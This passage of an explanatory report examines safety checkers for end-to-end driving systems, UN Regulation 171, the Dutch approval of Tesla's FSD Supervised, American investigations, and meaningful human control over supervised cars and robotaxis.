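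False interventions also occur outside simulators. On a real test track, the controller in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) briefly switched to its fallback because the planned path had changed abruptly, not because of any danger. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds on average, so computing time was not an obstacle, but the hardware tests showed that the controller needed conservative safety margins.

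### What manufacturers build

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA's classical safety stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. The stack is therefore meant to do more than check the network's path. NVIDIA also pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The website Self Driving Cars 360 describes NVIDIA's guardrails as rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking.

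The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP's safety tests. But those tests rate the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash, so the award doesn't show how much the second stack contributes. Kani gives no figures for how often the second stack overrides the network.

Waymo's robotaxis also use a checker. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a separate layer in the car that verifies the paths a generative model proposes. Waymo (2026) later called such a layer "non-negotiable" for cars without a supervisor and described it as AI-based. A learned checker can account for situations that no written rule covers. But the Simplex proof requires a checker that never accepts an unsafe action, and engineers can't easily prove that of another large network. They would have to rely on testing and on the planner and the checker failing at different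 times.

Waymo uses its design to argue against rivals that rely on a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the same concern led NVIDIA and Mobileye to add separate safety layers.

General Motors builds more of the structure into the system itself. Its *Compound AI* describes adding explicit constraints, basic physics and the rules of the road to end-to-end learning.

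Mobileye keeps RSS as a separate set of written rules. Mobileye's *Compound AI* describes these as principles that "don't need to be learned". The company also uses several sensors and algorithms for the same task, so it needs a way to resolve disagreements between them. A car could brake whenever the camera, radar or laser scanner detects a reason to, but that would triple the chance of needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, an account of a January 2025 talk.

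In slides for investors, Mobileye describes an alternative with three parts. A primary system estimates, for example, where the lane is. A guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If it isn't, the car uses a fallback system's estimate.

The result is wrong only if at least two of the three parts fail together. If each part fails independently with probability ε, the chance of an error is about 3ε², or three in a million when ε is one in a thousand. But suppose that in one of every hundred primary failures, low sun also causes the guardian to fail. This adds ten errors in a million, which makes the total error rate more than four times what the formula gives.

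### Asking the driver when two systems disagree

A supervised car can also call on the driver to settle a disagreement between two driving systems. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Arguing Machines* with the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, whose workings they couldn't inspect. They trained an end-to-end network on video from Teslas to predict steering angles, then added up the differences between its steering and Autopilot's over one second. A large total triggered a warning.

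The team tested the method on 420 hours of driving, during which Autopilot disengaged 6,500 times, either by itself or because the driver took over. The size of the disagreement predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage within five seconds.

That figure comes from a test with equal numbers of ordinary moments and moments around a disengagement. On the road, ordinary moments are far more common. The six seconds counted around each disengagement add up to only about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the method is wrong 9.6% of the time in both kinds of moment, about four in five of its warnings would be false, and a driver would see a false warning for nearly six seconds of every ordinary minute. A higher threshold would give fewer false warnings but miss more disengagements.

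Some of the disengagements may not have involved an Autopilot error, since drivers also take over to turn or leave the motorway. The comparison also covered only steering, so it couldn't warn of a failure to brake.

Two systems can also make the same mistake. In another experiment, the team compared two image-recognition networks, which disagreed on 23% of the images. Assuming that a person would label all of those images correctly, the first network's error rate fell from 25.2% to 10.7%. The remaining errors, about 42% of the original ones, occurred where both networks gave the same wrong answer. Both had learned from the same collection of pictures, as two driving networks might learn from data collected by the same fleet.

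The researchers installed their system in a Tesla, with a large screen showing both steering angles and a "disagreement detected" message. The system responded in less than 0.2 seconds. A few seconds' notice would help a driver who is already watching the road, but the message doesn't show which system is wrong or where to look.

Later designs often don't involve the driver. Argus gives control to its own fallback, and Mobileye's guardian chooses between two estimates. This makes sense for robotaxis, which have no driver. Other monitors detect signs of trouble without a second driving system. Yu and colleagues, whose own monitor compares a model's text with its path, list some that detect scenes unlike the training data and others that learn to predict when a network will fail. In a supervised car, such a monitor could alert the driver without taking control, so a false alarm would prompt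 a glance instead of a sudden stop.

### What the limits do for the supervisor

A good checker protects a supervisor who is slow or distracted, because it can respond in a fraction of a second and doesn't get tired. If it prevents nine in ten of a policy's dangerous errors, the supervisor has only one in ten left to catch.

A safety checker still lets through errors that it can't detect or has no rule for, such as when every sensor misses a lorry. As in the chemical plants Bainbridge described, the human supervisor is left with the errors that are hardest to automate away, and sees them even more rarely than before the checker was added.

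When the checker corrects the policy's mistakes, it can also make the policy look better than it is, as the backup braking for a cyclist did in the CW-Net tests. To correct this impression, the car could show the driver when the checker has stepped in. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues can trace every correction to a rule, so a car with their checker could list the corrections at the end of a trip, with entries such as "braked for an obstacle on the planned path". An owner who saw several such entries for cyclists would learn not to rely on the policy near them. False interventions would clutter the list, but they would also show the owner where the car tends to brake for no reason.

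How a checker brakes also affects the people supervising the car. Suppose the car is heading for a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s and the policy has failed to respond. With the values in the worked example, the gap becomes unsafe at 65 metres, and the car must start braking by about 55 metres. A manufacturer that wants fewer needless interventions could assume braking of 8 m/s² instead of 4. The gap would then become unsafe at 38 metres and braking could start as late as 28 metres, but the car would have to brake as hard as it can on many roads. Each intervention would be more abrupt and would give the driver behind less time to react.

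The later setting also makes it unsafe for a driver to wait for the checker. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² must see the need to brake while still 55 metres away. If the checker doesn't act until 28 metres, a driver who waits to see whether it will step in can no longer stop in time. Supervisors therefore have to act as if there were no checker, even though it will usually prevent a crash.

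Safety limits leave most decisions to the policy. A following-distance rule doesn't determine whether the car will change lanes, give way to a merging van or take the correct exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulated tests in which conventional safety checks failed to detect faulty high-level commands, because a car can drive safely and still be unable to reach its destination. The car succeeded more often with a checker that also considered its future options. But a supervisor still couldn't use that checker to predict which of several acceptable manoeuvres the car would choose.

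If manufacturers published these limits, owners could more easily notice when a car breaks one. An owner who knew that the car always keeps at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead could time the gap using a lamp post. If the car settled at one second, and nobody had just cut in, one of the rule's assumptions must have failed. The most dangerous possibility is that the car hasn't detected the vehicle ahead, so the owner should brake.

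## What approval rules demand and what regulators have found

Car makers in Europe already have to disclose many of a system's limits to a regulator, but not to the public. A national vehicle authority must approve a supervised car before they can sell it, normally under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the body through which countries agree common vehicle rules. Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which it equates with Level 2, and leaves the driver responsible whatever the car does.

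Its requirements differ in how strictly they bind. "The system shall" means the system must comply every time, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for occasions when the system can't comply. "Shall be designed to" covers things an authority can check more easily by studying the design than by watching the car. This works well for software built from written rules, but much less well for a trained network.

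### Override and controllability

Regulation 171 gives the driver's input priority over the system's:

- A driver who brakes harder than the system takes over the speed, and the system may not resume until the driver takes a separate action.
- A driver who accelerates harder than the system also overrides it, but afterwards the system resumes by itself.
- Steering overrides the system's steering, and the force needed may not exceed 50 newtons.

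Fifty newtons is about the weight of five kilograms hanging from the side of the wheel, and about fifty times the threshold in the Delft simulator. A car could therefore comply even if its wheel feels quite stiff to someone who grabs it in surprise.

The rule on controllability requires the system's actions to remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time, "so that the driver intervention can be safely performed at any time". But UNECE gives no figure for that reaction time. The manufacturer describes its strategy for keeping the system controllable, which might include limiting how sharply it steers, and the authority judges whether the strategy is good enough.

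This wording applies to "control actions by the system", so it covers a car that swerves more clearly than one that fails to brake for a stopped car, since failing to brake isn't an action. An authority could read the rule more broadly, but the general requirements don't specify the point by which a car must normally have started braking. That point largely determines how long a driver has to notice when the system fails to brake and gives no warning.

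Manufacturers must also list the conditions in which the system can work. If the system can't detect that it has left those conditions, the manufacturer has to convince the authority that this doesn't make it unsafe. This is probably the hardest part of the regulation for developers of end-to-end policies, because they know only the failures that testing has revealed.

### What the car must notice about its driver

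Above 10 kilometres an hour, the car has to respond when the driver looks away from the road. These are the latest times that the regulation allows, with the distance covered at 100 kilometres an hour:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more insistently, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
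| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Begun its procedure for stopping safely | 500 m |

Manufacturers may act sooner. Depending on the situation, a driver whose gaze returns for as little as a fifth of a second can count as attentive again, but the car must have a way to handle repeated short glances away.

The 2024 text also requires a reminder when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the driver is watching the road. It therefore doesn't allow prolonged hands-free driving.

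UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that drivers are more likely to trust better systems and supervise them less, and that a monitoring system is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The drivers at Gothenburg who watched an obstacle and hit it would have met the requirement to keep their eyes on the road.

### Manoeuvres the car starts by itself

Regulation 171 defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. A manoeuvre can begin in three ways: the driver commands it, for example with the turn signal; the car proposes it and the driver confirms; or the car announces it and goes ahead.

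Rules for letting the car go ahead were hard to write. The 2024 text calls for at least three seconds' notice "where possible", but the paragraphs meant for the general requirements contain only the word "Reserved".

If a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, it stays in its lane when the driver isn't paying attention. A car that needs no confirmation changes lanes unless the driver objects, so inattention removes a check on its decision. Writing for the road-safety group ETSC, Mütze argues in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that supervised cars should not start manoeuvres themselves until scientists agree that it is safe.

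A driver who has to approve twenty lane changes on one trip may start pressing the button without looking, which would make confirmation less protective than it seems. In a city, a car following a route also has to turn at one junction after another. But three seconds is little time for a driver to notice the message, check the mirror and cancel.

Three seconds' notice also wouldn't help with the pedestrian at the kerb, because this definition of a manoeuvre doesn't include braking in lane or failing to brake.

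Negotiators have kept working on these rules. In July 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave them study results on controllability and driver reactions, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*. A proposal of 14 April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars omit the hands-on reminder at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads that resemble motorways. It also clarifies how to test algorithms that don't follow written rules and may not behave the same way twice. The proposal went to a UN working party for formal review in May.

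That month's changes are part of a longer expansion of the rules. In April, ETSC said a package called the 02 series of amendments was forthcoming. At the start of July, ETSC was still preparing questions it wanted answered before any step to widen the rules.

### A maximum speed, but no standing margin

Regulation 171 requires the speed control that Tesla removed from its American cars. The driver must be able to set a maximum speed, and the car must not exceed the maximum in force. If the driver's maximum is below both the old and the new speed limit, it does not change when the limit does, so a driver in fog could keep the car at a low speed from one street to the next.

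Drivers may set a maximum speed above the limit, and the car then shows a visual warning. But UNECE forbids a default offset, a margin that the car adds to every limit. If a driver has chosen 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and enters a 30 km/h zone, the regulation requires the maximum to drop to 30 km/h until the driver deliberately raises it again. With the 50% margin that Tesla originally offered in Europe, the car could drive at 75 km/h in the first zone and 45 km/h in the second without the driver deciding anything further.

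Tesla's new 10% margin lowers those speeds to 55 and 33, but the margin still carries over when the speed limit changes during a drive.

### Why an end-to-end system needed an exemption

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which lets an authority exempt new technology from rules the technology can't meet. RDW points out that Ford had already obtained approval for hands-free motorway driving under the same article.

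In their presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) say that end-to-end systems may not meet all of Regulation 171, because engineers sometimes can't practically hold them to specific limits and because traditional tests assume repeatable behaviour.

The rule for lane changes shows what a specific limit looks like. A car moving out must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance that the car itself covers in one second. If the car travels at speed v and the approaching vehicle at speed u, the smallest permitted gap as the car crosses the lane marking is:

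Gap = (u − v) × A + (u − v)² / (2 × 3) + v × 1

The value of A is 0.4 seconds if the car has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving sideways towards the marking, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. A car that pulls out at 80 kilometres an hour in front of one doing 130 needs a gap of 60 metres if A is 0.4 seconds and 74 metres if it is 1.4 seconds.

A hand-written planner can include this formula directly. A policy that learned from human drivers doesn't contain it, and will pull out into smaller gaps than the formula allows if those drivers did. But ordinary code placed around the policy could still block the lane change, so this limit alone is weak grounds for an exemption.

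The ban on changing into a lane meant for oncoming traffic is a stronger case. Human drivers use that lane whenever a delivery van blocks a narrow street, but a car that obeyed the ban would have to wait behind the van.

Repeatability is a problem for testers. A policy that fails a particular test 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row. The tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

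To get an exemption under Article 39, a manufacturer has to explain why its technology conflicts with the rules and present test results showing at least the same level of safety as the rules provide.

### What RDW tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes more than 18 months of work. RDW staff spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads and made more than 1,000 test runs with their own equipment. They also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised to data from recent Teslas without it.

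That distance is too short to compare serious crashes. Tesla reports one major collision per 8.2 million kilometres driven in America with the system engaged. At that rate, 1.8 million kilometres would produce about 0.2 major collisions on average, so RDW must have relied mainly on more frequent events or on how the car behaved in tests. The cars were also test vehicles, whose drivers are probably more alert than an owner after six uneventful months.

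RDW's safety conclusion rests heavily on driver monitoring. In April, RDW stated that "continuous strict monitoring of the driver" made Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, it gave the same reason for a weaker claim, that the system was "at least as safe" as the others. In both statements, RDW compared the system with other assistance systems, not with an attentive person driving without one.

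So the argument depends on the monitoring compensating for the policy's mistakes. Strict monitoring can keep drivers off their phones, which may well make Tesla's system safer than a rival that checks less often. But it can't detect when a driver who is watching the road expects the car to brake.

In June, RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That averages only 600 kilometres per car, and RDW didn't make clear whether the system was on the whole time. At Tesla's American rate, the cars would have had about three major collisions over that distance, and the chance of none would be about 5%. Dutch roads may be safer, or RDW may not count a collision as relevant if another driver caused it.

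RDW could clear this up by publishing a monthly count of "safety-critical occurrences", along with the kilometres driven on the system. Regulation 171 already defines these occurrences as collisions with the system switched on that injure someone badly enough to need medical help or set off an airbag. The figures would let outsiders follow the system's record.

RDW's more recent statement is narrower. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that by late November RDW had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. Such incidents may still have occurred.

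### ETSC's questions and RDW's answers

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions, which it published as ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Its statements of April and June cover some of the same ground:

| What ETSC asked | What RDW has published |
|---|---|
| Is there evidence of a safety benefit beyond compulsory emergency braking and lane keeping? | Its conclusion and a summary of the tests; it cites commercially sensitive information as a reason for not always giving more |
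| How does the car judge that the driver's hands are available, and does it notice a phone in them? | Sensors monitor the eyes and hands; no method given |
| How does hands-off driving affect reaction times? | No figures |
| Did tests take place in other EU countries? | 1.8 million kilometres driven "in Europe"; no countries named |
| How did RDW deal with the American investigations? | American and European software versions are not comparable |
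| Did it test the system at night? | Tests in a wide range of conditions, including extreme weather; night not mentioned |
| How did it assess overreliance over days, weeks and months? | Driver monitoring and 18 months of testing; no study of long-term users |
| How does it monitor cars on the road? | Monthly reports in place of yearly ones |

The answer on monitoring is the most complete. The answer about American software is reasonable but incomplete. If the American and European versions aren't comparable, Tesla's American safety figures can't support the European system either.

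Tesla did use those figures. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes a November 2024 letter in which the company referred RDW to its safety report, and identifies several invalid comparisons behind Tesla's statistics. The Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, conceded in parliament that one could question the figures, according to a transcript on the website 1848, but said RDW had not based its decision on them. He refused to pause the approval, though he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament, according to Dutch News' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

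Publishing that research would answer more of ETSC's questions than another statement. RDW may have good evidence about reaction times and long-term use, but outsiders can't check an argument that relies on driver monitoring without knowing how often the monitoring fails.

### One assessment for many countries

The Dutch approval is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands until the whole EU accepts it, but other countries may already recognise it. Most countries that have done so haven't repeated the tests. Slovenia, for example, relied on the Dutch work, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. The growing number of approvals is therefore not independent evidence of safety, and any mistake by RDW affects drivers in every country that followed it.

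Nordic officials questioned the system's name, its handling of speed limits and its performance on icy roads, according to EVMagz. In Denmark, which recognised the approval on 10 June, the motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour (ETSC, 2026). Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), began its own assessment, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions, and recognised the approval on 10 November.

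Tesla has changed its system under pressure from governments. San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that the update includes the new name and lower speed margin that Germany wanted, and also requires hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour. RDW found that the existing approval still covered the changed system and informed the nine other countries then using it, IT之家 reports.

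A software update that changes a speed margin is easy to assess, but one that retrains the network is much harder because the system's behaviour may change in situations where no one expects it. Gouweleeuw and Mostert list assessing the effect of software updates among RDW's tasks after approval, but their slides don't explain how RDW would measure that effect.

ETSC also asked who would investigate a fatal crash. Europe has no equivalent of America's NTSB, which can examine a crash independently of the authority that approved the car. According to ETSC, RDW told other governments in July that if something happened in a country using its approval, it would contact that country's authorities to discuss it. RDW would then be helping to examine a system it had approved itself.

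EU approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety-related changes. If the vote succeeds, the approval will apply in every member state, including any that voted against it. A successful vote would also open discussions on changing the regulation so that later end-to-end systems might not need an exemption.

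### The United States: certify first, investigate later

American regulators don't approve cars in advance. The manufacturer certifies that its own car meets the safety standards, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigates if problems appear.

Suppose a system makes a certain dangerous error once in 10 million kilometres. The 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe before approval had an 84% chance of missing it. Tesla's 1.74 million paying users, if each drove 3,000 miles a year with the system on, would together encounter it about 840 times a year. Regulating after release is therefore much better at finding rare errors, but ordinary drivers are the ones who find them, and NHTSA learns of an error only if someone reports it or the data reach the agency. Tests before approval are better suited to frequent faults, such as the rolling stops in Tesla's early "assertive" profile.

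NHTSA has escalated one of its several inquiries into Tesla's system. That inquiry concerns whether the system detects when its cameras are impaired, for example by glare, and warns the driver. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA also questioned a function that it feared would encourage drowsy drivers to use the system. The agency asked how the function was consistent with manuals that told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

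The largest inquiry covers about 2.88 million Teslas and concerns traffic violations, including driving through red lights. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis. ETSC described it as still under way in June 2026.

NHTSA said this investigation would examine what warning drivers had of the car's next move and how much time they had to respond, which bears directly on whether they could have stepped in. At a red light, as with a stopped car ahead, that time depends on how late the car normally brakes.

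## Meaningful human control and responsibility for the car's actions

It seems unfair to blame a driver who had no warning that the car was about to run a red light and no time to stop it. Yet in supervised driving, the driver remains responsible. If the manufacturer doesn't accept the blame either, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody properly answers for the harm.

Meaningful human control is a standard meant to prevent such gaps. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, though they had no detailed theory of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing, and began to apply them to self-driving cars.

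### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Drivers slow down near a school because a child might run into the road. A car tracks that reason if it slows down near the school as the school day starts but would drive normally there at midnight.

A system can get the right answer for the wrong reason, so it matters what the car would do in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that slows near schools only because the traffic ahead slows has the same fault.

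The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon can fail this condition when its programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen with a supervised car if its engineers count on the owner to catch errors and the owner doesn't know what errors to expect.

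Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, an owner who is too tired to supervise the car is responsible for setting off, even if they are asleep when the car makes a mistake.

### Four properties for engineers

These conditions are too abstract to build from. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned them into four properties:

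1. The designers define where and how the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within those bounds.
2. The people and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A car fails this if it has handed back the steering while the driver believes it is still in control.
3. The people responsible have both the ability and the authority to control the system.
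4. The system's actions link explicitly to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property puts three things in order:

Responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Ability, authority and responsibility can't be measured on one scale, but ranking them this way shows why it is wrong to hold someone responsible for an event they could not have prevented.

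Under the fourth property, people who make a decision about the system should know that they are responsible for its consequences. After something goes wrong, it should be easy to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want developers to log such decisions, and they acknowledge that this demands more than the original tracing condition.

### Why a brake pedal may be neither enough nor necessary

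A brake pedal gives the driver authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues define ability to include having enough time, so a driver who can't stop before reaching a pedestrian lacks ability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue more generally that a person can be present, and even able to intervene, and still lack the information or options needed for meaningful control. They also require that people can understand the system's actual capabilities. The Gothenburg drivers who expected the car to deal with the obstacle lacked that understanding.

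A system can also be under meaningful human control with nobody steering. For example, the operator of a driverless shuttle might know that it can't interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists, run it only in a lane that keeps them out, and accept responsibility for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest this kind of separation as one way to keep such a vehicle under control. The operator makes the important decision before the shuttle sets off, with more time and information than anyone on board would have in an emergency.

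### A ticket for a speed the car chose

Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver protested, "I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on." The police replied that driver assistance doesn't replace the driver, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

The ticket seems fair under this account. Unlike a failure to brake, speeding usually lasts long enough to notice, the speed is on the screen, and the driver can correct it with a touch of the brake. The driver therefore had both authority and ability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the outcome.

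But the driver may not be the only one responsible. If the car was in the Mad Max profile, it was doing roughly what the driver had asked for, but in Standard, the speed was mostly the result of Tesla's choices. Tesla's developers decide whether a profile may exceed the limit and by how much, and they could prevent speeding with ordinary code. Only the driver gets the speeding ticket, although the speeding can also be traced back to the developers.

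Tesla's removal of the low speed cap makes it less fair to hold drivers responsible for the car's speed, because they have just as much responsibility as before but less authority to decide the speed in advance. A speeding ticket is still justified because they can brake, but they have to supervise a decision they used to be able to make themselves.

### Fatal crashes with redacted records

American manufacturers must report crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, which publishes the records. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted key parts of the public record.

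The word "engaged" leaves a lot open. NHTSA's reporting rule has a 30-second window, so the records can include crashes in which the driver had already switched the system off. A car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds. Responsibility for a car that crosses a median depends on what happened in that time:

- If the policy suddenly steered across, responsibility leads mainly to the people who developed and released it.
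- If the car had been warning an inattentive driver, much of the responsibility is the driver's.
- If the driver took over and then lost control, the question is whether the system left them in a situation they could handle.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two cars that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. A driving system might stop in a lane because it has wrongly detected an obstacle. Tesla also designed its system to stop when the driver ignores repeated warnings. If that was the reason, responsibility would lie with the driver and with whoever decided that stopping in a lane was an acceptable response.

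*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's driver-assistance crashes reached a record 236 in July 2026, including four fatal crashes that the public had not connected to the system. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases. The totals don't show that the software caused the crashes, since another driver can hit a car that is driving correctly. They also cover both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, so an end-to-end system was not necessarily driving.

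Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires only that someone understands the system and their own responsibility. Redaction doesn't necessarily violate it, because Tesla's engineers can still examine the data. However, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for links that people can inspect, and a victim's family can't inspect redacted data.

Other owners have an interest in the records too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that tracing is meant to help people prevent harm as well as assign blame. An owner who knew why two Teslas had stopped in live lanes could watch for the same problem.

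A public record of a fatal crash could be useful without revealing how the network works. It would give the software version, whether a person or the software was steering and braking during the last 30 seconds, and what warnings the car gave. In the Texas house crash, the NTSB disclosed how far the driver had pressed the accelerator, which matters greatly for responsibility but reveals nothing about how the network works. Manufacturers may fear that detailed reports would help competitors, but Waymo writes in its February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey that it doesn't redact the narratives in its crash reports.

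### A taxi without a wheel or pedals

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry that day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, including how far the certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards didn't apply.

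Cybercab passengers have no way to take control in an emergency, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026). Five months before the Cybercab entered service, Tesla told Markey in a letter that robotaxi riders can request help and speak to remote staff. Since passengers have no authority over the driving, they have no responsibility for it either. Responsibility is therefore simpler in one respect than with a supervised car, because Tesla can't blame a driver for failing to step in.

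A petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and it links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on 9 October, lists no crashes or injuries. The agency says it will evaluate the allegations before granting or denying the petition.

If the allegation is true, the car might not detect that the school zone is active, in which case it isn't tracking the facts. Or it might detect this and speed anyway, perhaps because it learned from people who do, in which case it isn't tracking the reason for the limit. Tesla could tell these failures apart by checking whether the car recognised the lower limit and by driving the same street with the zone active and inactive.

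The owner of a private Tesla could brake if the car drove too fast near a school. A Cybercab passenger who noticed the speed could only ask for help, and at 30 mph the car would pass through a 200-metre school zone in 15 seconds. People at Tesla have real control over this error because they can change how every robotaxi drives near schools, which no individual supervisor could do.

### What remote staff can do

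Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Their answers, sent in February and March 2026, show that most of these staff are advisers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, writes that its staff can't drive a truck remotely, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to. The table compares five of the companies. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the staff.

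| Company | Can staff advise the vehicle? | Can staff drive it? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Yes | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Yes | No | 0.10 to 0.14 seconds |
| Zoox | Yes | No | Up to 0.33 seconds |
| Waymo | Yes | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph | 0.15 seconds from the US, 0.25 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, and they can change its path | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

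Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's staff may take direct control only when the car is stationary, and may then drive it at up to 2 mph, or up to 10 mph if the automated system grants them access. They can also nudge the car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors and change its destination.

Low speeds make sense for remote driving because the car travels less far during a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, but only 1.3 metres at 16 kilometres an hour (10 mph).

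The vehicle largely handles emergency stops itself. Aurora's trucks pull over safely if nobody answers a request for help, and Waymo's cars look for a place to stop if they can't maintain a stable connection. Remote staff at these companies therefore don't replace a driver who is ready to brake.

Remote staff also don't watch every car. Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They respond when a car sends a request for help. This works when a car can't find a way around roadworks, but missing a school-zone sign wouldn't trigger a request, so neither remote staff nor a driver would get a warning.

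Remote staff can also give a car wrong advice. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Responsibility for this incident could fall on the person who gave the advice, the people who designed what that person saw on screen, and those who decided when the car should accept advice. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much these services depend on remote staff.

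Giving remote staff full control wouldn't by itself solve the problem. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 people as they learned to drive real cars remotely in Las Vegas for the company Vay. Over about 14,300 kilometres, safety drivers in the cars corrected the remote drivers' mistakes 183 times, or once every 78 kilometres. Interventions fell sharply over each person's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Training clearly helps, but remote drivers need a lot of practice even at an average speed of 21 kilometres an hour.

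### When driver, maker and law disagree

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons a system must track. They suggest that an automated car should always obey traffic law and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not an individual driver's interpretation of those rules. A car that always obeyed traffic law would not drive at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, no matter who wanted it to.

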